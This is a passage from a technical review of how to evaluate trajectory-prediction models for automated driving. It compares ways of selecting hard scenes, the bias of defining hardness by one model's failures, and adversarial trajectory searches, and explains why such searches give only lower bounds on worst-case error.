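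SAIL is also the name of Rao and colleagues' own prediction model. On the 1% of nuScenes samples that are hardest for Trajectron++, its mean final error is 1.58 m, 28.8% lower than the 2.22 m of the best earlier method. Rao and colleagues then tested each model on its own worst 1% of samples, which amounts to measuring the CVaR described in the previous section. SAIL again had the lowest error, but by only 8.4% (17.21 m against 18.78 m for the next model).

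These two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the second test uses six-second forecasts instead of two-second ones and includes different competing models. But there are reasons to expect a smaller lead in the second test. The 28.8% probably reflects, in part, the same luck of selection as Park and colleagues' top 1% results. SAIL is also trained to estimate the size of Trajectron++'s error, and the subset that produced the 28.8% was chosen by that error.

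### High error of a simple physical forecast

Makansi and colleagues rank scenes by the error of a Kalman filter, the reference model that Mercurius and colleagues also used. A small error means that the road user kept moving much as before, while a large one usually means a turn, a sudden stop or a pedestrian stepping around other people. Nobody enters a Kalman filter in a benchmark today, so this rule does not put a competing model at a disadvantage by choosing the scenes where that model failed.

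The filter's weakness is that it ignores the map and other road users. A car that follows a sharp bend produces a large error, although any model with a map can forecast the turn. A driver who runs a red light at constant speed produces almost no error.

On ETH/UCY, as in Mercurius and colleagues' tests, the filter's hardest scenes are not the hardest for a neural network. Makansi and colleagues report that Trajectron++ has a mean final error of 1.42 m on the filter's hardest 3% of scenes, 1.51 m on the hardest 2% and 1.23 m on the hardest 1%. The scenes in the hardest 2% but outside the hardest 1% must therefore average about 1.8 m. On nuScenes, the error does rise across the same three groups, from 0.98 m to 1.04 m to 1.21 m.

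The measured error depends heavily on which model is used to select the hard scenes. Makansi and colleagues proposed a training method that places hard examples close together in the network's internal representation, so that the network can learn what they have in common. Their model has an average final error of 0.30 m on nuScenes, a figure Rao and colleagues also give. Its error is 0.85 m on the 1% of scenes that are hardest for the Kalman filter, but Rao and colleagues report 2.85 m on the 1% that are hardest for Trajectron++. An error on the hardest 1% is therefore difficult to interpret unless the paper states which model was used to select those scenes.

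Giving hard examples more weight in training can increase the overall error, as resampling did in Park and colleagues' tests. When Makansi and colleagues tried it on ETH/UCY, the final error on the hardest 1% fell from 0.87 m to 0.76 m, but the error over all scenes rose from 0.32 m to 0.56 m.

### Short time to collision

Rules based on danger ignore the forecast and look at how close the road users came to a collision. Rao and colleagues use the inverse of the time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current velocities. For each road user, they take the highest value over the whole recording:

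$$r = \max_{t,\,j}\ \frac{\bigl[-\Delta c_j(t)\cdot \Delta v_j(t)\bigr]_+}{\lVert \Delta c_j(t)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta c_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ are the position and velocity of another road user $j$ relative to the one being forecast, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For a car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, $r$ is 20 × 10 / 20², or 0.5 per second, which means a time to collision of two seconds.

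Dangerous scenes are not always difficult to forecast. SAIL's final error at six seconds is 0.88 m on average, 1.70 m for the riskiest 2% of samples and 1.50 m for the riskiest 1%. The error is also lower for the riskiest 1% than for the riskiest 2% at every shorter forecast length, down to one second. Rao and colleagues suggest that the top of the risk ranking includes predictable hazards, such as a car that keeps following another too closely.

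Another problem is that the formula measures how fast two road users approach each other, not whether their paths meet. Suppose two cars pass in opposite directions at 10 m/s each, in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart. When they are also 3.5 m apart lengthwise, $r$ is 20 × 3.5 / (3.5² + 3.5²), or about 2.9 per second. That corresponds to a time to collision of about a third of a second, even though the cars will pass without touching. Unless the evaluator filters out such pairs, ordinary two-way traffic will rank above the car closing from behind.

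Time to collision also misses hazards that somebody handled well. If a driver notices a child near the kerb and slows down early, the time to collision stays long and the scene looks safe.

### Abrupt manoeuvres

For their third rule, Rao and colleagues use only the movement of the road user being forecast. They take a weighted sum of its highest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and highest yaw rate (the speed at which the heading turns), then sort the samples into four kinds of abrupt behaviour and a normal class. The table gives the mean final errors at six seconds for SAIL and for Q-EANet, an earlier model.

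| Behaviour | Q-EANet (m) | SAIL (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| High-curvature turn | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 | 1.41 |

The five classes rank in the same order for both models, so the order probably reflects the scenes more than the quirks of one model. The classes are easy to interpret, so an engineer who sees a large error for lane changes knows what kind of data to collect. But the differences are modest. Even abrupt lane changes have less than twice the error of normal driving, because many abrupt movements are foreseeable, such as a turn by a car in a turning lane.

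Jerk is also very sensitive to recording errors, since it is the third derivative of position. With ten positions a second, as in Waymo's data, one position that is off by 10 cm can add a false jerk of 3 × 0.1 / 0.1³, or 300 m/s³. A driver who goes from no braking to a deceleration of 8 m/s² in half a second produces a jerk of only 16 m/s³, so without careful smoothing the rule would mostly find tracks with recording errors.

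### Unfamiliar combinations of context

A scene can also be hard because nothing like it appeared in the model's training data. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tests this by withholding certain situations from training. It describes each road user's past second by an "ego" context and a social context. The ego context covers the road user's own movement, its lane and its distance from signs and crossings. ("Ego" here refers to the road user being forecast, not the automated vehicle.) The social context covers where its neighbours are, how fast they are closing in, and how far apart in time the road user and each neighbour would reach the point of conflict.

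A neural network compresses each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering method sorts the results into 11 types. That gives 121 possible pairs of types for each kind of road user. Stoler and colleagues withhold some of these pairs from training and test on them. In the closed-world test, both types appear in training but never together. The training data might include cars approaching a stop sign and cars with a cyclist close on the right, but no car in both situations. In the open-world test, at least one of the two types is missing from training.

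A small version of the prediction model MTR was trained on Waymo's data. The table shows how much its errors rise on the withheld pairs, compared with pairs that appeared in its training data.

| Measure | Closed-world | Open-world |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | +0.2% | +7.8% |
| minFDE | +7.8% | +19.0% |
| Brier-minFDE | +6.9% | +17.4% |
| Mean of the three | +5.0% | +14.7% |

Brier-minFDE includes the final error, so the means of 5.0% and 14.7% count that error nearly twice. The final error rises from 4.63 to 4.99 metres in the closed-world test and from 4.33 to 5.15 metres in the open-world test.

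Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this rise. Stoler and colleagues withheld the contexts with the highest average Kalman error, so their test scenes are about 20% harder by that measure than the comparison scenes. To compensate, they average the errors within classes of similar Kalman difficulty and then across classes. They also note that both test sets are harder by about the same amount, while the open-world rise is much larger, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters. A cleaner test would be to train a second model with the withheld contexts included and run both models on the same scenes, because the second model's remaining error would be due to difficulty alone.

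LongComp's contexts use only the road user's past, so a vehicle could in principle check whether its present situation resembles anything in the training data. The other rules depend on how the scene turned out, so a vehicle cannot apply them while driving.

### Rarity

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset of situations that Waymo selected because they are rare, with a frequency of less than 0.03%. It contains about 12 hours of driving in 4,021 segments, of which Waymo reserved 1,505 for testing. If the frequency is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of such situations would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving, about 70 times the length of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. According to *HERMES* (2026), which adds its own annotations to the dataset, the scenes include pedestrians and cyclists at risk, hidden road users and unusual behaviour.

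The dataset is for end-to-end driving, in which a single system turns camera images into a path for the ego vehicle, so results on it don't show how well a model forecasts other road users. Its scoring is still relevant to prediction. Waymo judged that existing measures work poorly when several paths would be reasonable, and introduced a Rater Feedback Score based on people's preferences among possible paths.

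Rarity is a weak guide to difficulty because, as Rao and colleagues note, a rare scene may be trivial to forecast and a common one may be very dangerous. A combine harvester on an empty road is unusual, but it will almost certainly continue straight ahead. Frequency also depends on how finely the evaluator divides situations. Left turns are common, but left turns across a tram line in heavy rain are rare, and any scene is unique if it is described in enough detail.

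### How much the subsets overlap

Rao and colleagues measured how much three of these rules agree on nuScenes. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of samples that two rules both select divided by the number that at least one of them selects. If two unrelated rules each select a fraction $p$ of the samples, they have $p^2$ in common and together cover $2p - p^2$, so the similarity expected by chance is $p/(2-p)$. The last column gives this value for comparison.

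| Share selected by each rule | Error and collision risk | Error and manoeuvre | Collision risk and manoeuvre | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 8.3% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

The samples with the largest Trajectron++ errors and the samples with the highest collision risk overlap about as much as two random selections would, and less than that at the strictest threshold. Of every 100 samples in the worst 5% for error, about three are also in the riskiest 5%, compared with the five expected by chance. Abrupt manoeuvres overlap somewhat more with both groups, at 9 and 11 samples in 100.

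Unrelated rules would show the same fall in overlap, as the last column shows, so the fall does not by itself support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that the three rules become more distinct in the extreme tail. The low overlap at every threshold is more important. Dangerous scenes would be hardly more common in a benchmark made of one model's worst errors than in a random sample, at least if the risk formula measures danger properly. If the formula also counts cars that pass each other safely, the true overlap could be larger.

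Four invented scenes show how such disagreement can arise. The entries are what one would expect from each rule.

| Scene | Learned model's error | Kalman error | Collision risk | Abrupt manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car follows a sharp bend | Low | High | Low | Yes |
| Driver runs a red light at constant speed, narrowly missing a car | High | Low | High | No |
| Driver repeatedly closes in on the car ahead | Low | Low | High | No |
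| Pedestrian turns back on an empty pavement | High | High | Low | Yes |

A safety engineer would care most about the red-light runner, which a subset based on Kalman error or abrupt manoeuvres would leave out.

### When one model's failures define hardness

Using one model's failures to define hard scenes is circular if that model is then compared with others on those scenes. Suppose that models A and B each fail in 1% of scenes and that their failures are independent. On the scenes where A fails, A has a failure rate of 100% and B has a failure rate of 1%. If B's failures define the subset, these rates are reversed. Real models share many of their failures, so the bias is smaller, but it still puts the model whose failures were used to select the scenes at a disadvantage.

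Test14-hard is a set of difficult scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark that simulates short drives from recorded scenes and scores them from 0 to 100 for qualities such as safety, progress and comfort. Cheng, Chen and colleagues introduced the set in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenes of each type. PDM-Closed is a planner with hand-written rules that follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes. This selection gives 280 scenes, although *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports 272.

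The table compares PDM-Closed with a version of Cheng and colleagues' learned planner and with an exact replay of the human driver's recorded path. The PDM-Closed scores are from the *Flow Matching* paper, and the others are from Cheng and colleagues. In the replayed setting, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive setting, simulated cars adjust their speed to the traffic ahead.

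| Surrounding traffic and scenes | PDM-Closed | Learned planner | Human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed, random scenes | 90.1 | 86.5 | 96.6 |
| Replayed, hard scenes | 65.1 | 72.7 | 91.6 |
| Reactive, random scenes | 91.6 | 80.6 | 77.4 |
| Reactive, hard scenes | 75.2 | 61.7 | 71.3 |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores higher than Cheng and colleagues' planner on random scenes but lower on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their planner generalising better to rare cases, but the way they chose the scenes would produce some reversal even if it didn't. PDM-Closed loses 25 points between the random and hard scenes, while the human path loses only five. So the hard scenes are slightly harder for everyone, but most of the drop seems specific to PDM-Closed.

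With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed is ahead on both sets of scenes. The human path scores poorly in reactive traffic even on random scenes, presumably because the simulated cars no longer behave like the ones the human driver was responding to. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simulated drivers with another reactive model and found that the planners' ranking on Test14-hard changed again on two of its measures. A ranking on hard scenes can therefore depend on the simulated drivers as well as the planners.

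This kind of selection is still useful for debugging. After fixing a model, an engineer can test it on the scenes where it used to fail to see whether the old faults are gone. Checking for new faults requires a separate test on all scenes.

A better way to compare models is to choose the scenes without using any competitor's errors, or to rank each model on its own worst scenes, as Rao and colleagues also did. The second method treats the models equally, but each model then faces different scenes. It shows how large a model's worst errors are, but not how the models compare on a particular kind of danger, such as red-light runners.

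### What low scores turned up

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) ran PDM-Closed on Val14, a nuPlan test split of 1,118 scenes, and examined the 51 scenes where it scored below 60 to see how it failed.

| What went wrong | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared and made a collision imminent | 7 |
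| Simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision while merging | 4 |

In 28 of the 51 scenes, the problem was in the simulation or the data. Another 13 were simple situations that the planner handled badly. The other ten might have been difficult, but Hallgarten and colleagues have doubts about those too. The pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did, and the simulated drivers could not detect a vehicle in the next lane until it had moved into theirs. The search found no lane changes that required interaction with other drivers.

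Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built 80 scenes by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to recorded ones. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on these scenes. Artificial scenes like these avoid the faults above, but making them realistic is a separate problem.

### Three causes of a large error

A forecast can be far from the recorded path because the model is weak, because the past did not reveal the future, or because the recorded path is wrong. For a single forecast path, the expected squared error splits into these parts. Let $x$ be everything the model receives, $\hat{y}$ its forecast position, $Y$ the true future position, and $\mu(x)$ the average of all the futures that can follow from $x$. The recording gives $Y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the labelling error. If that error averages to zero and is independent of the true future, then

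$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \hat{y}-(Y+\varepsilon)\rVert^2 \mid x\bigr] = \underbrace{\lVert \hat{y}-\mu(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{weak model}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert Y-\mu(x)\rVert^2 \mid x\bigr]}_{\text{unrevealed future}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 \mid x\bigr]}_{\text{wrong track}}$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast. The other two would be the same for a perfect model with the same input, so they cannot count against the model.

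Suppose a driver at a junction is equally likely to wait or go, and four seconds later will be either at the stop line or 20 m beyond it. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint, which is always 10 m off. With two predicted paths, the minimum error (the error of the closer path) can be zero whether the driver waits or goes. Predicting several paths therefore removes much of the error that comes from not yet knowing a driver's decision, when the possible futures are few and foreseeable.

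It helps less with behaviour that nothing in the past suggested. Makansi and colleagues show a pedestrian who unexpectedly stops and walks back, which they report neither their method nor others can forecast. Rao and colleagues describe failures in which the reason for braking was hidden from view, and others at junctions where the input did not include the traffic lights. At one junction, a car stopped at the line while SAIL predicted it would drive on.

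Anyone who could see a red light would have predicted that stop. So whether the future can be predicted from the past depends on the model's input, and errors like this are a reason to improve that input. Rao and colleagues propose radio links that would let vehicles share what they detect and traffic lights broadcast their state.

A collision is just as bad whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, so a safety assessment of the whole vehicle should include scenes with unforeseeable outcomes. The prediction model's confidence in these scenes also matters. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to "drives on" at a junction where its input doesn't show the traffic lights, that confidence is unjustified even when the car does drive on. Displacement error doesn't measure this. Many similar scenes are needed to check whether forecasts made with 99% confidence come true 99% of the time.

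Selecting the scenes with the largest errors makes the problem worse, because it favors scenes with unforeseeable futures or faulty tracks. Suppose that in 10,000 scenes a model makes errors of 5 m in 100 scenes because the model is weak there, 8 m in 50 scenes where the future was unforeseeable, and 30 m in 20 scenes with faulty tracks. All its other errors are below 2.5 m. The worst 1% then consists of the 20 scenes with faulty tracks, the 50 with unforeseeable futures and only 30 of the scenes where the model is weak, with a mean error of 11.5 m. If a new version halves every error due to weakness, the mean falls to 10.75 m, a drop of less than 7%.

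### Telling the causes apart

To separate the causes, an evaluator needs information beyond the scene's error score. They could look for other recordings with nearly the same past, ask people to forecast the scene, or have someone track the road users again from the raw sensor data. The table lists the expected result of each check.

| Cause of the error | Recordings with a similar past | People's forecasts | Second tracking |
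|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Futures mostly agree with this one | Mostly right | Same path |
| Unrevealed future | Futures vary widely | Wrong or divided | Same path |
| Wrong track | Futures mostly differ from this one | Disagree with the recording | Different path |

Comparing similar recordings gives a direct estimate of how much of a driver's next action is not revealed by what came before. If 40 drivers approached a junction in the same way and 20 of them went, no model could have predicted from their approach which ones would. Rare scenes have few close matches, so this check is least reliable for the scenes where it would be most useful. It also depends on how similarity is defined, much as rarity does.

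Human forecasts can help test whether a scene was predictable, and they do not require matching scenes. People are probably poor at estimating a position in metres eight seconds ahead, so it would be better to ask them which of a few manoeuvres will follow. If a group reliably forecasts the right manoeuvre from only the tracks and map that the model received, the model missed something. If they succeed only when they see the camera images, the problem is the model's input, which may leave out a pedestrian's glance or a lit indicator. A wrong human forecast is weaker evidence that the scene was unpredictable, because a model may notice patterns that people overlook.

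These checks take too much work to do on a whole dataset, but only the scenes with the largest errors need them. The worst 1% of Waymo's test set is small enough for people to review scene by scene.

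## Searching for the worst case with adversarial trajectories

A recorded scene tests a prediction model on only one set of past movements. If the car ahead had driven 30 cm further to the left for a second, the forecast might have been far worse, and no way of sorting the recordings would reveal this. Adversarial testing searches for the small change of this kind that increases the prediction error most.

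Zhang and colleagues present the search as an attack, in which a hostile driver follows a computed path to mislead an automated vehicle alongside. The search is also useful where nobody expects an attack, because some of the bad forecasts could happen without a hostile driver. The computed paths often vary in speed or acceleration, and a small share of ordinary paths do too.

### The optimisation problem

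Let $X$ be the recorded past positions of the chosen vehicle, $Y$ its recorded future, $f$ the prediction model and $E$ an error measure such as ADE. The tester adds shifts $\delta$ to the past positions, choosing them from the constraint set $C$. The worst-case error for the scene is

$$e^{*} = \max_{\delta\in C}\ E\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)$$

The model, the map, the other road users and the recorded future stay the same. Some later researchers doubt that a vehicle could always follow its recorded future path after an altered past.

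Zhang and colleagues limit each shift to 1 m. Lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane would still be inside it after a 1 m shift. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their means in the dataset.

Besides ADE and FDE, the search maximises the forecast's average deviation to the left, right, front or rear. A deviation to the left can make a car driving straight seem to change lanes, and one to the rear can make it seem to brake.

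Nobody can try every permitted set of shifts. In Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, the past path consists of six positions with two coordinates each. With just ten possible shifts for each of these 12 coordinates, testing every combination would take a trillion runs of the model for a single scene.

### Gradient search

The usual shortcut is to follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each shift. Training a neural network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters and reduce its error. Here the parameters stay fixed, and the tester adjusts the input to increase the error. Zhang and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

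1. Start with small random shifts.
2. If the altered path breaks a limit, shrink all the shifts by the same factor until it no longer does.
3. Run the model on the altered path and compute the error.
4. Compute the gradient and move each shift a little in the direction that increases the error.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times, and keep the shifts that gave the largest error.

In the general form of the method, with step size $\alpha$, each round computes

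$$\delta^{m} = \Pi_C\bigl(\delta^{m-1} + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} E\bigr)$$

where $\Pi_C$ replaces any shifts outside the constraint set with the nearest permitted ones. This is projected gradient ascent. Papers usually call it projected gradient descent, because they minimise the negative of the error.

A constant-velocity model is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a car drives straight ahead. The model draws a line through the car's last two positions, half a second apart, and extends it for six more half-second steps. The tester may shift each of the two positions sideways by up to 0.2 m, with no other limits. If the tester shifts the latest position left by $a$ and the earlier one left by $b$, the forecast at step $k$ is off by $a + k(a-b)$. As long as this error is positive at every step, the ADE is $4.5a - 3.5b$, so the gradient is $4.5$ for $a$ and $-3.5$ for $b$. With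 a step size of 0.02, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Latest position, $a$ (m) | Earlier position, $b$ (m) | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.20 (cut from 0.23) | −0.14 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.20 (cut from 0.29) | −0.20 (cut from −0.21) | 1.60 |

A change of 20 cm has produced an average error of 1.6 m, because the model treats the shifts as sideways speed and projects that speed forward for three seconds. Any model that extrapolates motion will do this to some extent, so a large adversarial error is not enough by itself to conclude that a neural network has learned an unreasonable rule.

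### Searching without the gradient

Gradient search is a white-box method, so the tester needs access to the model's internals. It also fails if some part of the model's calculation has no usable gradient. A black-box search needs only the model's outputs, so an outside tester could run it on a supplier's software.

Zhang and colleagues' black-box method is particle swarm optimisation. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles, each of which is a complete set of shifts $\delta_i$ with a direction and speed of change $v_i$. In the standard form of the method, every round updates each particle by

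$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1\,(p_i - \delta_i) + c_2 r_2\,(g - \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + v_i$$

$p_i$ is the best set of shifts particle $i$ has reached so far, $g$ is the best any particle has reached, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each particle keeps some of its previous motion while moving towards $p_i$ and $g$. Zhang and colleagues used ten particles, an inertia $w$ of 1, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, and at most 100 rounds. That comes to about 1,000 model runs per scene, compared with about 100 for the gradient search.

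On Apolloscape, the two methods produced very similar errors, although the swarm needed larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the problem is easy enough to solve without gradients because the shifts only change positions on a plane and the limits are tight.

### Zhang and colleagues' results

The main experiment used the gradient search on three models (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) and three datasets (Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes). This made ten combinations, because Trajectron++ ran on nuScenes both with and without a map. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random scenes from each dataset. Trajectron++ predicts several paths, and they scored only the most probable one.

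With shifts of up to 1 m, ADE rose by 167% on average and FDE by 150%. Searches aimed at a particular direction moved the forecast by an average of 2.03 m sideways or 3.84 m lengthwise. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation was more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues think a deviation this large is likely to change the automated vehicle's decisions.

That threshold makes more sense for sideways deviations than for lengthwise ones, which the 62.2% also seems to include. A forecast that places a car 1.85 m too far back still puts it in the correct lane. If the car is fast, such a forecast would not count as a miss at three seconds under Waymo's metric.

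The average increase also combines very different results. On NGSIM, FQA's ADE rose by 30%, from 5.44 m to 7.05 m, while Trajectron++'s more than quadrupled, from 2.31 m to 9.64 m. A percentage increase depends heavily on the size of the original error, so reports should also give the errors in metres.

Zhang and colleagues tested tighter limits and longer attacks only on Apolloscape, where the attack with the standard 1 m limit was more effective than average.

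| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Sideways deviation (m) | Lengthwise deviation (m) | Deviations over 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 1 m limit | 239% | 206% | 2.49 | 6.31 | 53.6% |
| One forecast, 0.2 m limit | 86% | 80% | 1.31 | 1.40 | 27% |
| Three seconds of forecasts, 1 m limit | 142% | 127% | 0.95 | 1.55 | 22% |

With the limit reduced to a fifth, or 20 cm, the rise in ADE is still more than a third as large as before. Shifts of 20 cm would be hard for another driver to notice.

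The three-second attack has to spoil six consecutive forecasts, made half a second apart. This is harder than spoiling one because the forecasts share most of their input. The latest position in one forecast's input is the second-latest in the next, and a shift that does the most damage in one place may do little in the other. The three-second figures are probably more relevant than the single-forecast figures for a vehicle that keeps replanning, since it may have a better forecast to act on half a second after a bad one.

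ADE was higher in scenes where the vehicle's average acceleration was above 1 m/s², such as turns at junctions and stops at stop lines, than in calmer scenes. The difference was 31% without an attack and 20% with one. The result of an adversarial search therefore depends partly on the scenes it starts from, so the search does not replace selecting hard scenes.

When Zhang and colleagues deleted half or all of the other road users from the input, the error under attack stayed about the same. A real attacker cannot know exactly what other road users will do, so this finding makes a real attack easier. In 75 scenes with GRIP++, the attacker had to forecast the other road users' movements, and the errors still reached 95% of those obtained with full knowledge.

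### Transfer between models

A tester without access to a model can compute an altered path on a substitute and then try it on the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues did this with each pair of models. The table shows the error on the tested model as a percentage of the error on the model used for the search, averaged over their six error measures.

| Tested model | Search run on FQA | Search run on GRIP++ | Search run on Trajectron++ |
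|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

About 90% of the transferred paths increased the error, so the models share some weaknesses. But the effect on Trajectron++ was small. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because it uses more motion features than the other two models. Someone who tested Trajectron++ only with transferred paths would conclude that it is robust, although paths found by searching on Trajectron++ itself produce large errors.

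### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues' results date from 2022, and their models from 2019 and 2020. Newer tests confirm that small changes can cause large errors, but the size of the effect varies widely. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked Trajectron++ and a newer model, ADAPT. They used left turns from a driving simulator (L-GAP) and recordings of German roundabouts (rounD). Their gradient search altered the vehicle's control inputs instead of its positions, so that a real car could follow the resulting path. The table gives the ADE in metres for the undefended models.

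| Model and dataset | Unaltered | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On the roundabouts, changes of at most 25 cm multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by 22%. On the simulator data, with the same limit, Trajectron++'s error rose by 40% and ADAPT's by 60%. A result such as "attacks increase the error by 167%" therefore applies only to the models and scenes tested.

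In March 2026, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, turned the problem around. Their search looks for the smallest change that pushes the error above a preset threshold $\theta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr) > \theta$$

The search begins with a randomly altered path whose prediction error already exceeds the threshold, and moves it towards the recorded path until the error is only just above the threshold. It then alternates between changing the path at about the same distance from the recorded one and moving it closer. Any move that takes the error below the threshold is rejected. This only requires checking whether the error for each altered path is above the threshold, so the search works without gradients or the exact size of the error.

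Li and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, with up to 1,000 model queries per scene. Average displacement error rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, with average changes of 0.12 to 0.45 m. On Apolloscape, the share of missed forecasts rose from 8% to 61% for GRIP++ and from 3% to 55% for Trajectron++.

The rise in error partly reflects the thresholds that Li and colleagues chose. On Apolloscape they required an ADE above 3.5 m, and the two models ended at 4.68 m and 4.23 m. On nuScenes they required 7.5 m, and the models without a map ended at 8.27 m and 8.15 m. Once a path is over the threshold, the search has no reason to increase the error further. The size of the change is more informative, since a robust model should need a larger one. (For Trajectron++ with a map, the average ADE under attack was only 4.05 m, well below the threshold.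 Either the search failed in many scenes or this test used a lower threshold.)

They also tried to shift a vehicle's forecast by at least 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise, so that the vehicle seemed to be starting a different manoeuvre. This worked in 76% to 81% of cases for the models without a map and in 41% for Trajectron++ with a map.

None of these tests includes MTR v3, ModeSeq or QCNet, the models that stand out in the Waymo results. They might be more robust because they are more accurate and use detailed maps, but the results for Trajectron++ and ADAPT give no reason to assume this.

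### Why a search gives a lower bound

Whatever shifts $\hat{\delta}$ a search returns, they are only one permitted choice, so the error they cause cannot exceed the true worst case:

$$E\bigl(f(X+\hat{\delta}),\,Y\bigr) \le e^{*}$$

A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack shows very little because a better search might have succeeded. A weak search therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. In the constant-velocity example, a tester who stopped after one round would report 0.875 m instead of 1.6 m. A weak search has the same effect in Li and colleagues' method, where it returns a larger change than the one needed to make the model fail.

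Small details of the method, such as how it enforces the limits, can also affect the result. Suppose that in the same example, the tester shrinks both shifts by the same factor whenever one of them exceeds 0.2 m, instead of cutting back only that one. With plain gradient steps, the search then settles at shifts of 0.20 m and −0.156 m and an ADE of 1.44 m. The model, the limits and the objective are the same, and more rounds would not raise the ADE.

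Published results show that these searches can miss the worst case on real models. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from L-GAP. Under limits modelled on those of Zhang and colleagues, a search for the largest ADE reached 2.03 m, but a search for the largest FDE produced an ADE of 2.31 m, so the first search had missed permitted paths with a higher ADE. The reverse happened with a slightly different position limit, where the search for the largest FDE reached 4.12 m and the search for the largest ADE produced an FDE of 5.52 m.

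The 2026 roundabout results contain another sign of an incomplete search. A looser limit permits everything that a tighter one does, so the true worst-case error can't fall when the limit is raised. ADAPT's error nevertheless falls slightly, from 0.655 m with a 0.25 m limit to 0.654 m with a 0.5 m limit. Schumann and colleagues also defended a version of ADAPT by averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input. On L-GAP, that version's error falls further, from 1.56 m with a 0.5 m limit to 1.43 m with a 1 m limit.

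Li and colleagues report that their method outperforms particle swarm search with the same number of queries. They argue that fixed physical limits break up the space of permitted paths and trap the swarm at poor solutions. If so, some earlier black-box results understated the worst case. But the comparison may have favoured their method, because they first measured how large its changes were and then limited the swarm to changes of that size.

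An upper bound requires a proof that covers every permitted change. For models that average over noisy inputs, a theorem gives a region that contains the output with high probability if the change is small enough. Schumann and colleagues cite this theorem to support their defence, but they test it with attacks, which give only lower bounds.

### What to publish with the number

An adversarial error means little without the limits on the altered trajectory, the search method, the number of steps and the objective. The limits can matter most. In 2025 tests by Schumann and colleagues, the ADE was 0.115 m on unaltered data. Shifting positions with no physical limits raised it to 4.05 m, about 35 times as high. It rose to only 0.25 m, roughly double, when the altered path had to follow from feasible acceleration and steering and the vehicle's future had to stay close to its recorded path. Both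 tests used the same model, scenes and 0.9 m limit on past positions.

The search objective also depends on how the tester scores a model that predicts several paths. The studies above score either the most probable path or the mean over all paths, whereas most benchmarks score the best of six. A best-of-six error is presumably harder to raise, because the search has to move all six paths away from the true one. An adversarial ADE is therefore not comparable with a minADE from a leaderboard.

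| Detail to publish | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Schumann and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
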